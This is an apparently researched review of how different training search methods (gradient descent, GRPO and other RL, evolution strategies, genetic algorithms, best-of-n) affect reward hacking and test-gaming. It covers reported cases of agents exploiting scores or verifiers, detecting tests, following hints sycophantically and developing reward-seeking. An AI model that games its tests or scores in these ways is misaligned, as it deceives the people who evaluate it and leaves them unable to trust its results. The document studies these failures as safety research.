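# How the choice of training search process affects test-gaming: evolution, reinforcement learning and gradient descent compared

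## Test-gaming and the kinds of search that can produce it

Test-gaming is getting a good score by means that the test's designers did not intend, whether by exploiting the test or by detecting it. Machine learning systems are prone to it because they are produced by a search process that proposes changes to a system, scores the results, and keeps or strengthens whatever scored well. This process may be gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, reinforcement learning (RL), evolutionary search, or picking the best of several samples. Researchers have many anecdotes about such systems gaming their scores, but they know much less about whether the choice of search process changes the odds of gaming when the scoring method stays the same.

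*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used two search processes to train a language model to answer briefly, with the same flawed score for both. The score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. Models trained with GRPO, an RL method, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent. Models trained with evolution strategies reached a comparable score without doing so. Whether the search process explains this difference depends on what "gaming" means here, how the two methods work, and what else differed between the runs.

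### Score, intended objective and exploit

The score is the number a search process is designed to raise: reward in RL, fitness in evolutionary search, and the negative of the loss in training on examples. The intended objective is what the designers wanted the score to measure. An exploit is a behaviour that raises the score without achieving the intended objective. Most researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

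*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults in the score from faults in the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Its best-known example of a faulty score is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an RL agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored on average 20% above human players without finishing the race. A benchmark built on StarCraft II had both faults. Agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged them again. After the designers prevented this, the agents broke the simulator.

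A model can learn to pass a test almost every time while giving almost no correct answers. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training raised the share of answers that an automatic test accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 answers. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before GRPO began, so the training did not introduce the exploit.

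Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write S(π) for the average score of policy π and V(π) for its average value under the intended objective. The score is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

S(π′) > S(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no change that raises it can lower the number of clean rooms. But once the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, a score is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it is constant.

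The definition assumes nothing about how a search moves from one policy to the next. It determines whether an exploit exists but not whether a given search will find it, which the choice of search process could affect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, as a score that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that policy visits. A search that moves far from the base policy can then reach states and actions where the score no longer correlates with the true reward.

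### Exploiting, detecting and deliberately gaming a test

A system can exploit a test without recognizing that it is being tested. The CoastRunners agent, for example, would circle the lagoon in any copy of the game. Test detection means behaving differently in response to cues that distinguish the test from real use, as when digital organisms evolved to play dead while an experimenter was measuring them. A system can do this without understanding what a test is, as long as some cue reliably accompanies scoring.

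A system engages in deliberate training-gaming when it scores well because it represents the training process and aims to do well in it, for whatever further reason. Behaviour alone seldom establishes this. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded by human judges for grasping an object and learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. Trial and error with approval as the reward would produce this apparent trick just as well in a network that doesn't represent the judges at all.

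### How each search process changes a system

Let θ be the list of all the system's parameters, α the learning rate (the step size), and π(y|x; θ) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives output y to input x. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ, which points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.

**Gradient descent on fixed examples** needs a loss L(θ) with a computable slope. For a language model that imitates given answers, L is the average of −log π(y|x; θ) over the example pairs (x, y). The update is

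θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ).

Every parameter moves a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the target outputs never change.

**Policy-gradient RL** has no target outputs. The model produces an output y, and something returns a reward R, which may come from a game, a human or a program with no usable slope. The aim is to raise the average reward, the sum over all outputs of π(y|x; θ) R(y). Its gradient contains ∇π, which equals π ∇log π, and so the whole gradient is an average over the model's own outputs of R ∇log π. One can estimate that by sampling. The oldest such method, REINFORCE, uses

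θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇log π(y|x; θ),

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output reduces the noise of the estimate and leaves its average unchanged. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less so.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from a group. The model gives G answers to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i receives the advantage

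Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

This number replaces R − b for every token of the answer. If one answer in eight gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much a single batch can change the answers' probabilities, and its standard form penalizes moving away from a reference model.

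**A genetic algorithm** keeps a population of N complete parameter lists. In the version that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, applied to networks of over four million parameters, each generation begins by scoring every member. The T best become parents, a step known as truncation selection. The algorithm then picks a parent at random N − 1 times and makes a mutated copy,

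θ′ = θ + σε,

where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the mutation. The best member also passes on unchanged. Beyond deciding who ranks in the top T and who is best, the size of the score has no effect.

**Evolution strategies (ES)** also add noise to parameters, but combine the results into one step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, draw n noise vectors ε₁ to εₙ, run the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ to get a score Fᵢ, and set

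θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ).

Each update multiplies every noise vector by its score, averages the results, and adds that average, times the learning rate α, to the parameters. Recent work on language models rescales the scores to a mean of zero and includes the factor 1/σ in α, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In **best-of-n**, a model produces n outputs for the same input, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change, but the model and the selection step together amount to a new policy with its own output probabilities, so we can compare that policy with a trained model.

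### KL divergence

The usual yardstick for such comparisons is the KL divergence, a measure of how far a new output distribution q has moved from the original p:

KL(q‖p) = average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log(q(y)/p(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when two distributions are identical, and one nat if every output the model now produces is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was before training. Many RL set-ups subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This penalty has become less common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many recent training set-ups for reasoning models switch it off.

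For best-of-n, researchers long calculated the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is individually improbable and n is not too large, as with long texts.

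A model's outputs can change little even when its parameters change a lot. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same language model on an arithmetic task with ES and with GRPO, reaching similar accuracy. ES moved the outputs on that task by 0.21 nats, compared with 0.38 for GRPO, but its change to the parameters was 87 times larger.

### Where the search processes really differ

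Reinforcement learning (RL) normally trains neural networks by gradient descent, so the common contrast between the two is misleading. *DeepSeekMath* describes both RL and imitation of fixed examples with one formula that multiplies ∇log π of an output by a coefficient. When a model imitates fixed examples, the outputs come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, whereas under GRPO, an RL method, the model generates the outputs and the coefficient depends on the reward. Such and colleagues also class evolution strategies (ES) as gradient-based, because the weighted average of noise vectors in ES approximates a gradient. They reserve "gradient-free" for the genetic algorithm.

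More useful distinctions are where the random variation enters, what the method differentiates, and what the score acts on.

| Search process | Where variation enters | What the method differentiates | What the score acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on fixed examples | Order and choice of examples | The loss itself | All parameters, through the slope of the loss |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | The model's outputs | Log-probability of sampled outputs, never the reward | The weight of each output |
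| Evolution strategies | The parameters | Nothing; it estimates a slope from scores | The weight of each noise vector |
| Genetic algorithm | The parameters | Nothing | Which networks have offspring |
| Best-of-n | The model's outputs | Nothing | Which single output survives |

Salimans and colleagues describe policy gradients and evolution strategies (ES) as two ways of smoothing the same non-smooth objective. Policy gradients add noise to the actions, while ES adds it to the parameters. The difference matters in long tasks, because a policy gradient estimate sums a noisy term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. ES avoids that growth by drawing its noise once per episode.

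### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in gaming to the search process, an experimenter has to rule out other causes. The methods must use the same score function and preferably reach the same score, since a method that games less may simply have optimised less. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) does this for image generators by training every method until its aesthetic score approaches 6.0, then comparing the methods on other measures.

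The starting model also affects test-gaming. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies gaming under RL using models from late 2024, the last generation before RL on automatically checkable tasks became a standard part of training. It uses these models because earlier exposure to RL could mask or mimic the effect under study. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the starting model already readily produced wrong answers that the verifier accepted, which shows how much a search can inherit from its starting model.

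Test-gaming also depends on the amount of optimisation and the training settings. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that in coding agents, the gap between the measured and the real score widens as the step budget grows. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the point in RL training at which reward hacking begins shifts with model size, the number of sampled attempts, the learning rate and even the order of the prompts. Two RL runs can therefore differ in test-gaming even though they use the same kind of search.

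No experiment can hold all of this fixed at once. Two methods that reach the same score will often have used different numbers of samples, and a "step" of ES is not equivalent to a step of GRPO. Such and colleagues had this problem when they compared the genetic algorithm with RL methods on Atari games. They gave the genetic algorithm a billion game frames, but had to compare it with published results for a slower method at 200 million. Qiu and colleagues equalised the number of training samples in their arithmetic experiments, but they tuned RL separately for each model and used the same setting for ES throughout. The sensible remedy is to report gaming throughout training, against score, samples and KL divergence, so that readers can see whether the ranking of methods depends on which measure is used.

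Most known cases of test-gaming fall well short of this standard. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved, and they regard RL as exceptionally prone to exploits. The anecdotes are good evidence that test-gaming occurs, but they cannot support a ranking of search processes, because a typical entry describes one process on one task, and nobody counted the runs without test-gaming. Skalse and colleagues mention the CoastRunners boat, which was trained with RL, alongside an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. These cases differed not only in search process but also in how they were scored, what materials were available and what flaws could be exploited.

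## How an exploit is found and how fast it spreads

An exploit can spread only after some sample or candidate shows it. Whether that happens depends on how many tries the search makes and on what the starting system already tends to do. The update rule then determines how fast the exploit replaces honest behaviour.

### The chance of finding an exploit

Suppose that each try produces a certain exploit with probability p, and that the tries are independent. All n tries miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it appears at least once with probability

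1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the exploit (p = 0.00001), the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5% in 10,000 tries and 99.995% in 1,000,000. A developer who inspects a few thousand samples before training will therefore probably miss an exploit that is almost certain to appear in a long training run.

Current training runs involve a great many attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of RL that generated over 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. An exploit with a 0.001% chance of appearing in each attempt would turn up about a thousand times in such a run. In practice an exploit works on only some tasks, so only the attempts at those tasks count. Best-of-n sampling makes far fewer attempts per prompt. With 16 samples, the chance of drawing the same exploit is 0.016%, and it is no higher on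 the next prompt because the model has not changed.

Training changes p, which the formula treats as constant. For example, an exploit might require five unusual decisions in a row, each with probability 1/10, so that p is again 0.00001. If only the complete sequence raises the score, the search has to find all five in the same try. If each decision raises the score a little, the search can learn them one at a time, and each takes only about ten tries to find. Training can also make an exploit harder to find by concentrating the outputs on a few kinds of answer before the exploit has appeared.

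### Mutation, token sampling and parameter noise

In RL on a language model, variation comes from sampling tokens, so the probability of a long exploit is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an exploit requires several unlikely choices, the model will almost never sample it, unless it already tends to make the later choices once it has made the first.

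With parameter noise, as in evolution strategies, a single random draw affects every action in the episode. If a small change in the parameters makes an agent jump off a ledge whenever an enemy is near, a strategy that needs twenty such jumps takes one lucky draw instead of twenty. Here p is the share of nearby parameter settings that produce the exploit. That share may be zero if the noise is too small to change any decision that matters, while very large noise destroys the skills the exploit depends on.

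Mutation in a genetic algorithm has the same effect within an episode, but its changes accumulate across generations. A mutated network that survives becomes the starting point for further mutations, so a lineage can assemble an exploit gradually if the intermediate stages score well enough to survive.

These differences matter most when the search starts from a random network. A pretrained language model already has strong tendencies, which change p far more than the choice of search process can change n. In the earlier example of an exploit that takes five decisions, if pretraining has raised the probability of each decision to 50%, p rises from 0.00001 to 0.03, and 100 tries have a 96% chance of finding the exploit. For an exploit that takes twenty decisions, the same change raises p from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁶, and no feasible number of extra samples could have the same effect. Public code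 includes programs that recognise their test inputs and return the expected answers, so a model trained on a lot of it doesn't have to discover the trick during the search.

Parameter noise also benefits from this prior knowledge. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the region around a pretrained model's weights is dense with parameter settings that do well on particular tasks. Its algorithm, RandOpt, perturbs the weights at random, tests the resulting models and combines the predictions of several of them. If settings that produce exploits are also dense in this region, evolution strategies will find exploits much more easily around a pretrained model than around a random one.

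The starting model thus strongly influences which behaviors get scored. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations, as well as which actions, the reward function ever evaluates. Sometimes the exploit does not have to be discovered during training, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where any search process would have had it in its first batch.

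### The Q*bert bug

A very simple evolution strategy found one well-known exploit from a random start. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied an algorithm from the 1970s to eight Atari games. In each update, the algorithm makes 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, plays one episode with each, and moves the parameters towards a weighted average of the best 50. The network always takes the action with the highest output, so apart from a random delay at the start of each episode, all the variation comes from the parameter noise.

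In Q*bert, a game about hopping between platforms while enemies give chase, the algorithm found two exploits. In one, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the agent could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Another agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit, but the game did not advance to the second level. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues could not explain why. The exploit was also unreliable, as the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes that differed only in their starting conditions.

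The numbers fit the discovery formula well. Each update tests 798 networks, so a thousand updates test about 800,000 perturbations. At an early checkpoint, after two hours of training or a billion game frames, none of the three Q*bert runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After ten hours the averages were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, so only one of the three runs had scores on the scale the bug produces.

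The case does not show that evolution strategies are especially good at finding bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran their own version of the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, with the same network and computing time, and its best Q*bert run averaged 12,775. One algorithm found the bug in one of three runs and the other in none of three, which is too little evidence to rank them. The researchers also did not train an RL agent under the same conditions, and two features of their set-up made exploits more rewarding than they are in many RL experiments. They did not cap individual rewards, which RL researchers often do to stabilise training. They also let an episode continue after the agent died, so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. Ending each episode at the first death would have stopped the suicide cycle after one round, whatever the search process.

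### How fast an exploit spreads

Suppose the search has found an exploit, and a model chooses between it and an honest strategy. The honest strategy earns a reward of 0.8 and the exploit earns 1.0, so the exploit's margin is D = 0.2. Let p be the share of outputs that use the exploit, starting at 0.001. The average reward is then 0.8 + Dp.

A softmax policy, the kind with which language models choose tokens, gives each strategy a number called a logit and turns the logits into probabilities. With two strategies, only the difference x between the exploit's logit and the honest one matters:

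p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so that dp/dx = p(1 − p).

Plain policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. The exploit's logit rises at the rate Dp(1 − p) and the honest logit falls at the same rate, so x grows at 2Dp(1 − p). Multiplying by dp/dx gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²D.

A rare exploit spreads slowly because the model seldom samples it and because, when its probability is tiny, an increase in its logit raises that probability only slightly.

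Natural policy gradient removes one of these brakes. It measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, instead of by how much the parameters change. Here that means dividing the gradient with respect to x, which is Dp(1 − p), by a factor p(1 − p) known as the Fisher information. Then x grows at the constant rate D, and

dp/dt = p(1 − p)D.

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some softmax policy-gradient dynamics take this form, with each action's value replacing biological payoff. The qualification "some" is important, as the two formulas show.

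Under the replicator equation, x starts at log(0.001/0.999) = −6.9 and has to reach zero for the exploit to make up half of the outputs. At 0.2 per unit of time this takes about 35 units. For plain policy gradient, integration gives

1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 log(p/(1 − p)) = 2Dt + constant.

The left side has to climb from about −1,013 to zero, and dividing by 2D = 0.4 gives roughly 2,500 units.

In the evolutionary case, a population of candidates replaces the softmax policy, and each generation consists of five copies of every candidate in the top 20% of the previous generation. As long as exploiters make up less than 20% of the population, they are all in the top 20%, so their share multiplies by five each generation. It goes from 0.001 to 0.005, 0.025, 0.125 and then 0.625, so exploiters are a majority after four generations.

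These time units are not comparable between methods, because a unit of gradient time depends on the learning rate and a generation may require thousands of episodes. We can still compare how each method's figure changes when the exploit becomes rarer or its margin shrinks.

| Method | Share 0.001, margin 0.2 | Share 0.00001, margin 0.2 | Share 0.001, margin 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 2,500 units | 250,000 units | 25,000 units |
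| Natural policy gradient | 35 units | 58 units | 345 units |
| Copying the top 20% | 4 generations | 7 generations | 4 generations |

An exploit that is a hundred times rarer at the start takes a hundred times as long to spread under plain policy gradient, but less than twice as long under the other two methods. If its score advantage over honest work is ten times smaller, it spreads ten times more slowly under both gradient methods and just as fast under copying. Compared with the gradient methods, copying therefore favours exploits that score only slightly better than honest work, provided that the population is large enough to contain one. A population of a thousand would probably not contain an exploit whose expected share is 0.00001.

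When scores are exact, the margin doesn't affect how fast an exploit spreads under copying, but in noisy tests it matters there too. Suppose scores vary between evaluations, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the margin. Some lucky honest candidates then displace exploiters from the top 20%, and a rare exploit multiplies by about 2.8 per generation instead of 5. With a standard deviation of 1, the factor falls to 1.3.

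These equations leave out some complications of real training. A network's strategies share parameters, so strengthening one can change another. Optimisers also rescale the gradient, so the behaviour doesn't exactly match that of either the plain gradient or the natural gradient. A genetic algorithm also mutates the copies it makes, which may break the exploit in the offspring.

### Why GRPO can act like selection by rank

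Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel the margin altogether. Let one answer in a group of G beat all the others by D, and let the others have equal rewards. The winner stands D(G − 1)/G above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is D√(G − 1)/G. Its advantage is therefore

[D(G − 1)/G] / [D√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1).

In a group of 8 this is 2.6, and in a group of 64 it is 7.9, whether the winner leads by 0.2 or by 0.002. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small lead does count for less.)

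The canonical evolution strategy in the Q*bert experiment has the same property because it uses only the ranks of the scores. Its weighting formula gives the best of the 50 selected perturbations about 8% of the weight in the average. The winning network, which scored nearly a million, therefore had no more influence than if it had come first by ten points. Salimans and colleagues' version also replaces raw scores with ranks, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues say this reduces the influence of outliers.

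GRPO only partly resembles selection by rank, because it preserves the relative distances between rewards when a group has three or more reward levels. Rarity also remains a problem. If the exploit's share of answers is 0.001, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain it. If all the honest answers earn exactly 0.8, the remaining groups are ties and provide no learning signal.

The advantage GRPO gives an exploit also depends on how honest successes are distributed across tasks. Many tasks give a reward of either 0 or 1, so an average honest reward of 0.8 can arise in two ways. If the model solves every task 80% of the time, a typical group containing one exploit also has several honest answers that pass, and the exploit gets the same modest advantage as they do (0.38 if seven of the eight answers pass). If the model always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, an exploit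 on one of the unsolved tasks is the only answer that passes, and it gets the full advantage of 2.6. GRPO therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks the model can't solve honestly, which is a reason to expect more gaming when developers add very hard problems to the training set. Measurements are needed to show how often RL variants actually game their scores.

### When honest behaviour has a head start

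Most models begin training with a third option, which is to fail. We can add failure to the example with a reward of 0 and set the initial shares to 0.899 for failure, 0.1 for honest success and 0.001 for the exploit.

Under plain policy gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the strategy's share of outputs times its reward minus the average reward. The average starts at 0.081, so the honest logit initially rises at 0.1 × 0.719, or 0.072, and the exploit's logit at 0.001 × 0.919, or 0.0009. The honest logit rises almost eighty times as fast, even though the exploit has the higher reward, because the model samples the honest strategy much more often. After about 75 units of time, honest answers make up 99% of outputs and the exploit's share has dropped to about 0.0003.

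With exact gradients and unlimited time, the exploit still takes over. Once failures have almost disappeared, the honest strategy stops gaining, while the exploit keeps its lead of 0.2. But this happens far later than in the example with two strategies, and a run that stops before then will appear free of test-gaming.

Natural policy gradient gives much weaker protection against the exploit. The logarithm of the ratio of exploit to honest answers rises by 0.2 per unit of time, regardless of how common either one is. It starts at log(0.01) = −4.6, so exploit answers become as common as honest ones after 23 units. The update rule can therefore change how long the honest phase lasts, even when the starting model and rewards are the same.

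Both calculations assume exact gradients. In practice, RL estimates gradients from a limited number of samples. If the batches are small and the steps large, a few early samples of the exploit can make two runs that began identically diverge. This is less likely, but still possible, when the initial probability of gaming is low.

### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

The same reasoning extends from single strategies to general traits, such as agreeing with the user or thinking about the grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the change with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. Give every output a score s for how strongly it shows the trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait score of a given output is fixed, the average trait level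 T changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that do. The paper calls this hitchhiking.

A small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each included a trait that was correlated with an action's quality but was not part of the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change, just as training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries.

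They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that "another person" had suggested a certain option, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, each using 128 sampled answers, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint in the evaluation.

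The paper presents this as sycophancy that hitchhikes on correct answers, but it is also close to a plain exploit, because copying caused the reward in training rather than merely accompanying it. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the score without any arithmetic.

The estimates from Price's equation closely followed the measured changes. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because the equation holds for any update. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* describes the equation in general as an accounting correspondence, not an independent law. To calculate ω, Soubki and colleagues needed the model's probabilities before and after each update, so their method can attribute a change to selection only after it has happened. That is useful for auditing, but forecasting needs further assumptions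 about what makes ω large.

The essay *Physics of RL* makes such assumptions for one trait, reward-seeking, a form of deliberate training-gaming that it loosely defines as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. In its toy model, each rollout either contains such reasoning or relies on a task-specific habit. Both routes can in principle reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more often rollouts take it. Progress in one environment carries over to similar environments, but progress on one route does not improve the other.

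In a single environment, reward-seeking beats the local habit if it starts out more successful, or if it starts level and improves fast enough to pull ahead. Adding environments favors reward-seeking, because a habit that works in one environment may be useless in the next, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can help in all of them and so is reinforced in each. When all the environments have the same parameters, the equations reduce to those of a single environment with faster learning, and the speed-up grows with the number of environments.

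The model therefore predicts that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking can win out even if its initial probability is very low. The boundary where this happens is nearly a straight line when variety and initial probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with unequal environments gave the same result, assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over to other environments at least as well as local skills do.

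The model's conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions. A commenter on the essay objected that the model assumes reasoning about reward adds no overhead. If such reasoning still requires local skill in every environment, training may not develop it. The essay calls several of its simplifications unrealistic, including the complete separation between the two routes, and it proposes tests but doesn't report any. One proposed test is to fine-tune language models to have a known initial rate of reward-seeking and a known advantage from it, train them on different numbers of environments, and check whether the boundary falls where the essay's model predicts.

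In December 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

The authors report verifying the decomposition empirically across RL pipelines. Whether varied training favours reward-seeking still depends on how well such reasoning transfers between tasks. Measurements of reward-seeking in trained models do not yet agree. Apollo Research and OpenAI found an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce on the open model Olmo 3.

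## Which of several equally scoring solutions a search prefers

Suppose a coding model can pass every test in a suite either by solving the problems or by recognising the test inputs. Both solutions earn full marks, so the score cannot distinguish them. A search may still reach one more often than the other, and this tendency is called its implicit bias.

Researchers disagree about where this bias comes from. If it comes mainly from the architecture, every search process should find much the same solutions, but if the optimiser adds its own bias, changing the search process could change how often a system games its test. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and toy models, where nobody counted exploits. The nearest equivalent to an exploit in those studies is a network that fits all its training examples but fails on new ones, because it gets a full score without learning the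 task.

### How parameters map to behaviour

A large network computes the same function at many parameter settings. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call the rule that assigns a function to each setting the parameter-function map. Random search draws settings at random and keeps those that fit the training data, so it returns each fitting function in proportion to the volume of parameter space that produces it. If simple functions fill most of the volume that fits the data, random search will mostly return simple functions, and other searches may do the same.

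Mingard and colleagues tested this on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and stopped each run once it made no training errors. They identified the function each run had learned by its answers on 100 other images, which allow about 10³⁰ possible functions, and counted how often SGD found each function in a million runs. To approximate random sampling, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

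The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. The average error on the further images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The two probabilities of a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That is close on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude but less reassuring for test-gaming, because an exploit that appears in 1% of runs under one search could still appear in 5% under another.

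Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried an even cruder search, which they call guess and check. It draws random weights until the network classifies every training image correctly. With very few training images, the resulting networks reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang points out in slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that the network, with over 10,000 parameters, can fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Random draws seldom produce weights that do this.

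*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the architecture. It reports that the result persists with a different loss function but disappears with an architecture that lacks the usual preference for simple functions.

Evolutionary search has a similar bias. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) evolved bit strings that encode a set of square tiles and which edges stick together. The tiles assemble into a shape, and all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles had the same, maximal fitness. The 17 most symmetric shapes still made up about 30% of the outcomes.

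A symmetric shape repeats its parts, so it needs fewer distinct kinds of edge. That leaves more of the bit string free to vary, and random mutation produces the shape more often. Johnston and colleagues express the general relationship as an upper bound on the probability P(p) that a random genome produces outcome p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) approximates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants of the map. If a = 1, an outcome that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling about a thousand times lower. The frequencies in random samples also predicted the frequencies in the evolutionary runs. Johnston and colleagues add that a strong bias in which variants arise can outweigh differences in fitness, so a simple exploit could beat an elaborate honest solution that scores slightly higher.

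Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of the volume argument for networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D, chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data, the random network's error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound holds because each small network extends to an enormous volume of large ones that compute nearly the same function. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, with an explanation 10 wide and 3 deep, wdWD is 300,000, far less than the large network's roughly nine million parameters.

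The theorem protects against memorisation but not against every exploit, because its error measure uses fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. If an exploit gives the same answers as the honest solution on all such inputs, the theorem applies equally to both and doesn't show which one the network has learned. The two differ only on other inputs, such as those a system receives after the test.

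### What the optimiser adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that its set-up had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving the network.

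Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the original initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check was unaffected because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications. Chiang had already noted in slides that the two methods look alike only among networks with similar losses, and that SGD does much better without that restriction.

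Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but SGD still improved almost all of them. The best solutions therefore fill only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the data, and SGD moves towards them. Wider networks helped SGD but not guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks tended to do worse with both methods, so the harm from depth seems to come from the architecture.

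The amount of data may explain much of the difference from Mingard and colleagues' result. Ten thousand images rule out far more functions than sixteen do, so the optimiser has less influence on which function is learned. If that is right, the choice of search matters most where the score only loosely specifies behaviour, which is also where exploits are easiest to find.

Johnston's bound can be used to roughly compare the effect of the optimiser's preference with that of simplicity. If a = 1 and outcomes lie close to the bound, a tenfold preference by the optimiser has the same effect as a 3.3-bit difference in complexity. That could decide between an exploit and an honest solution of nearly equal complexity, but it would hardly matter if one took fifty bits more to describe.

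### Parameter noise and narrow exploits

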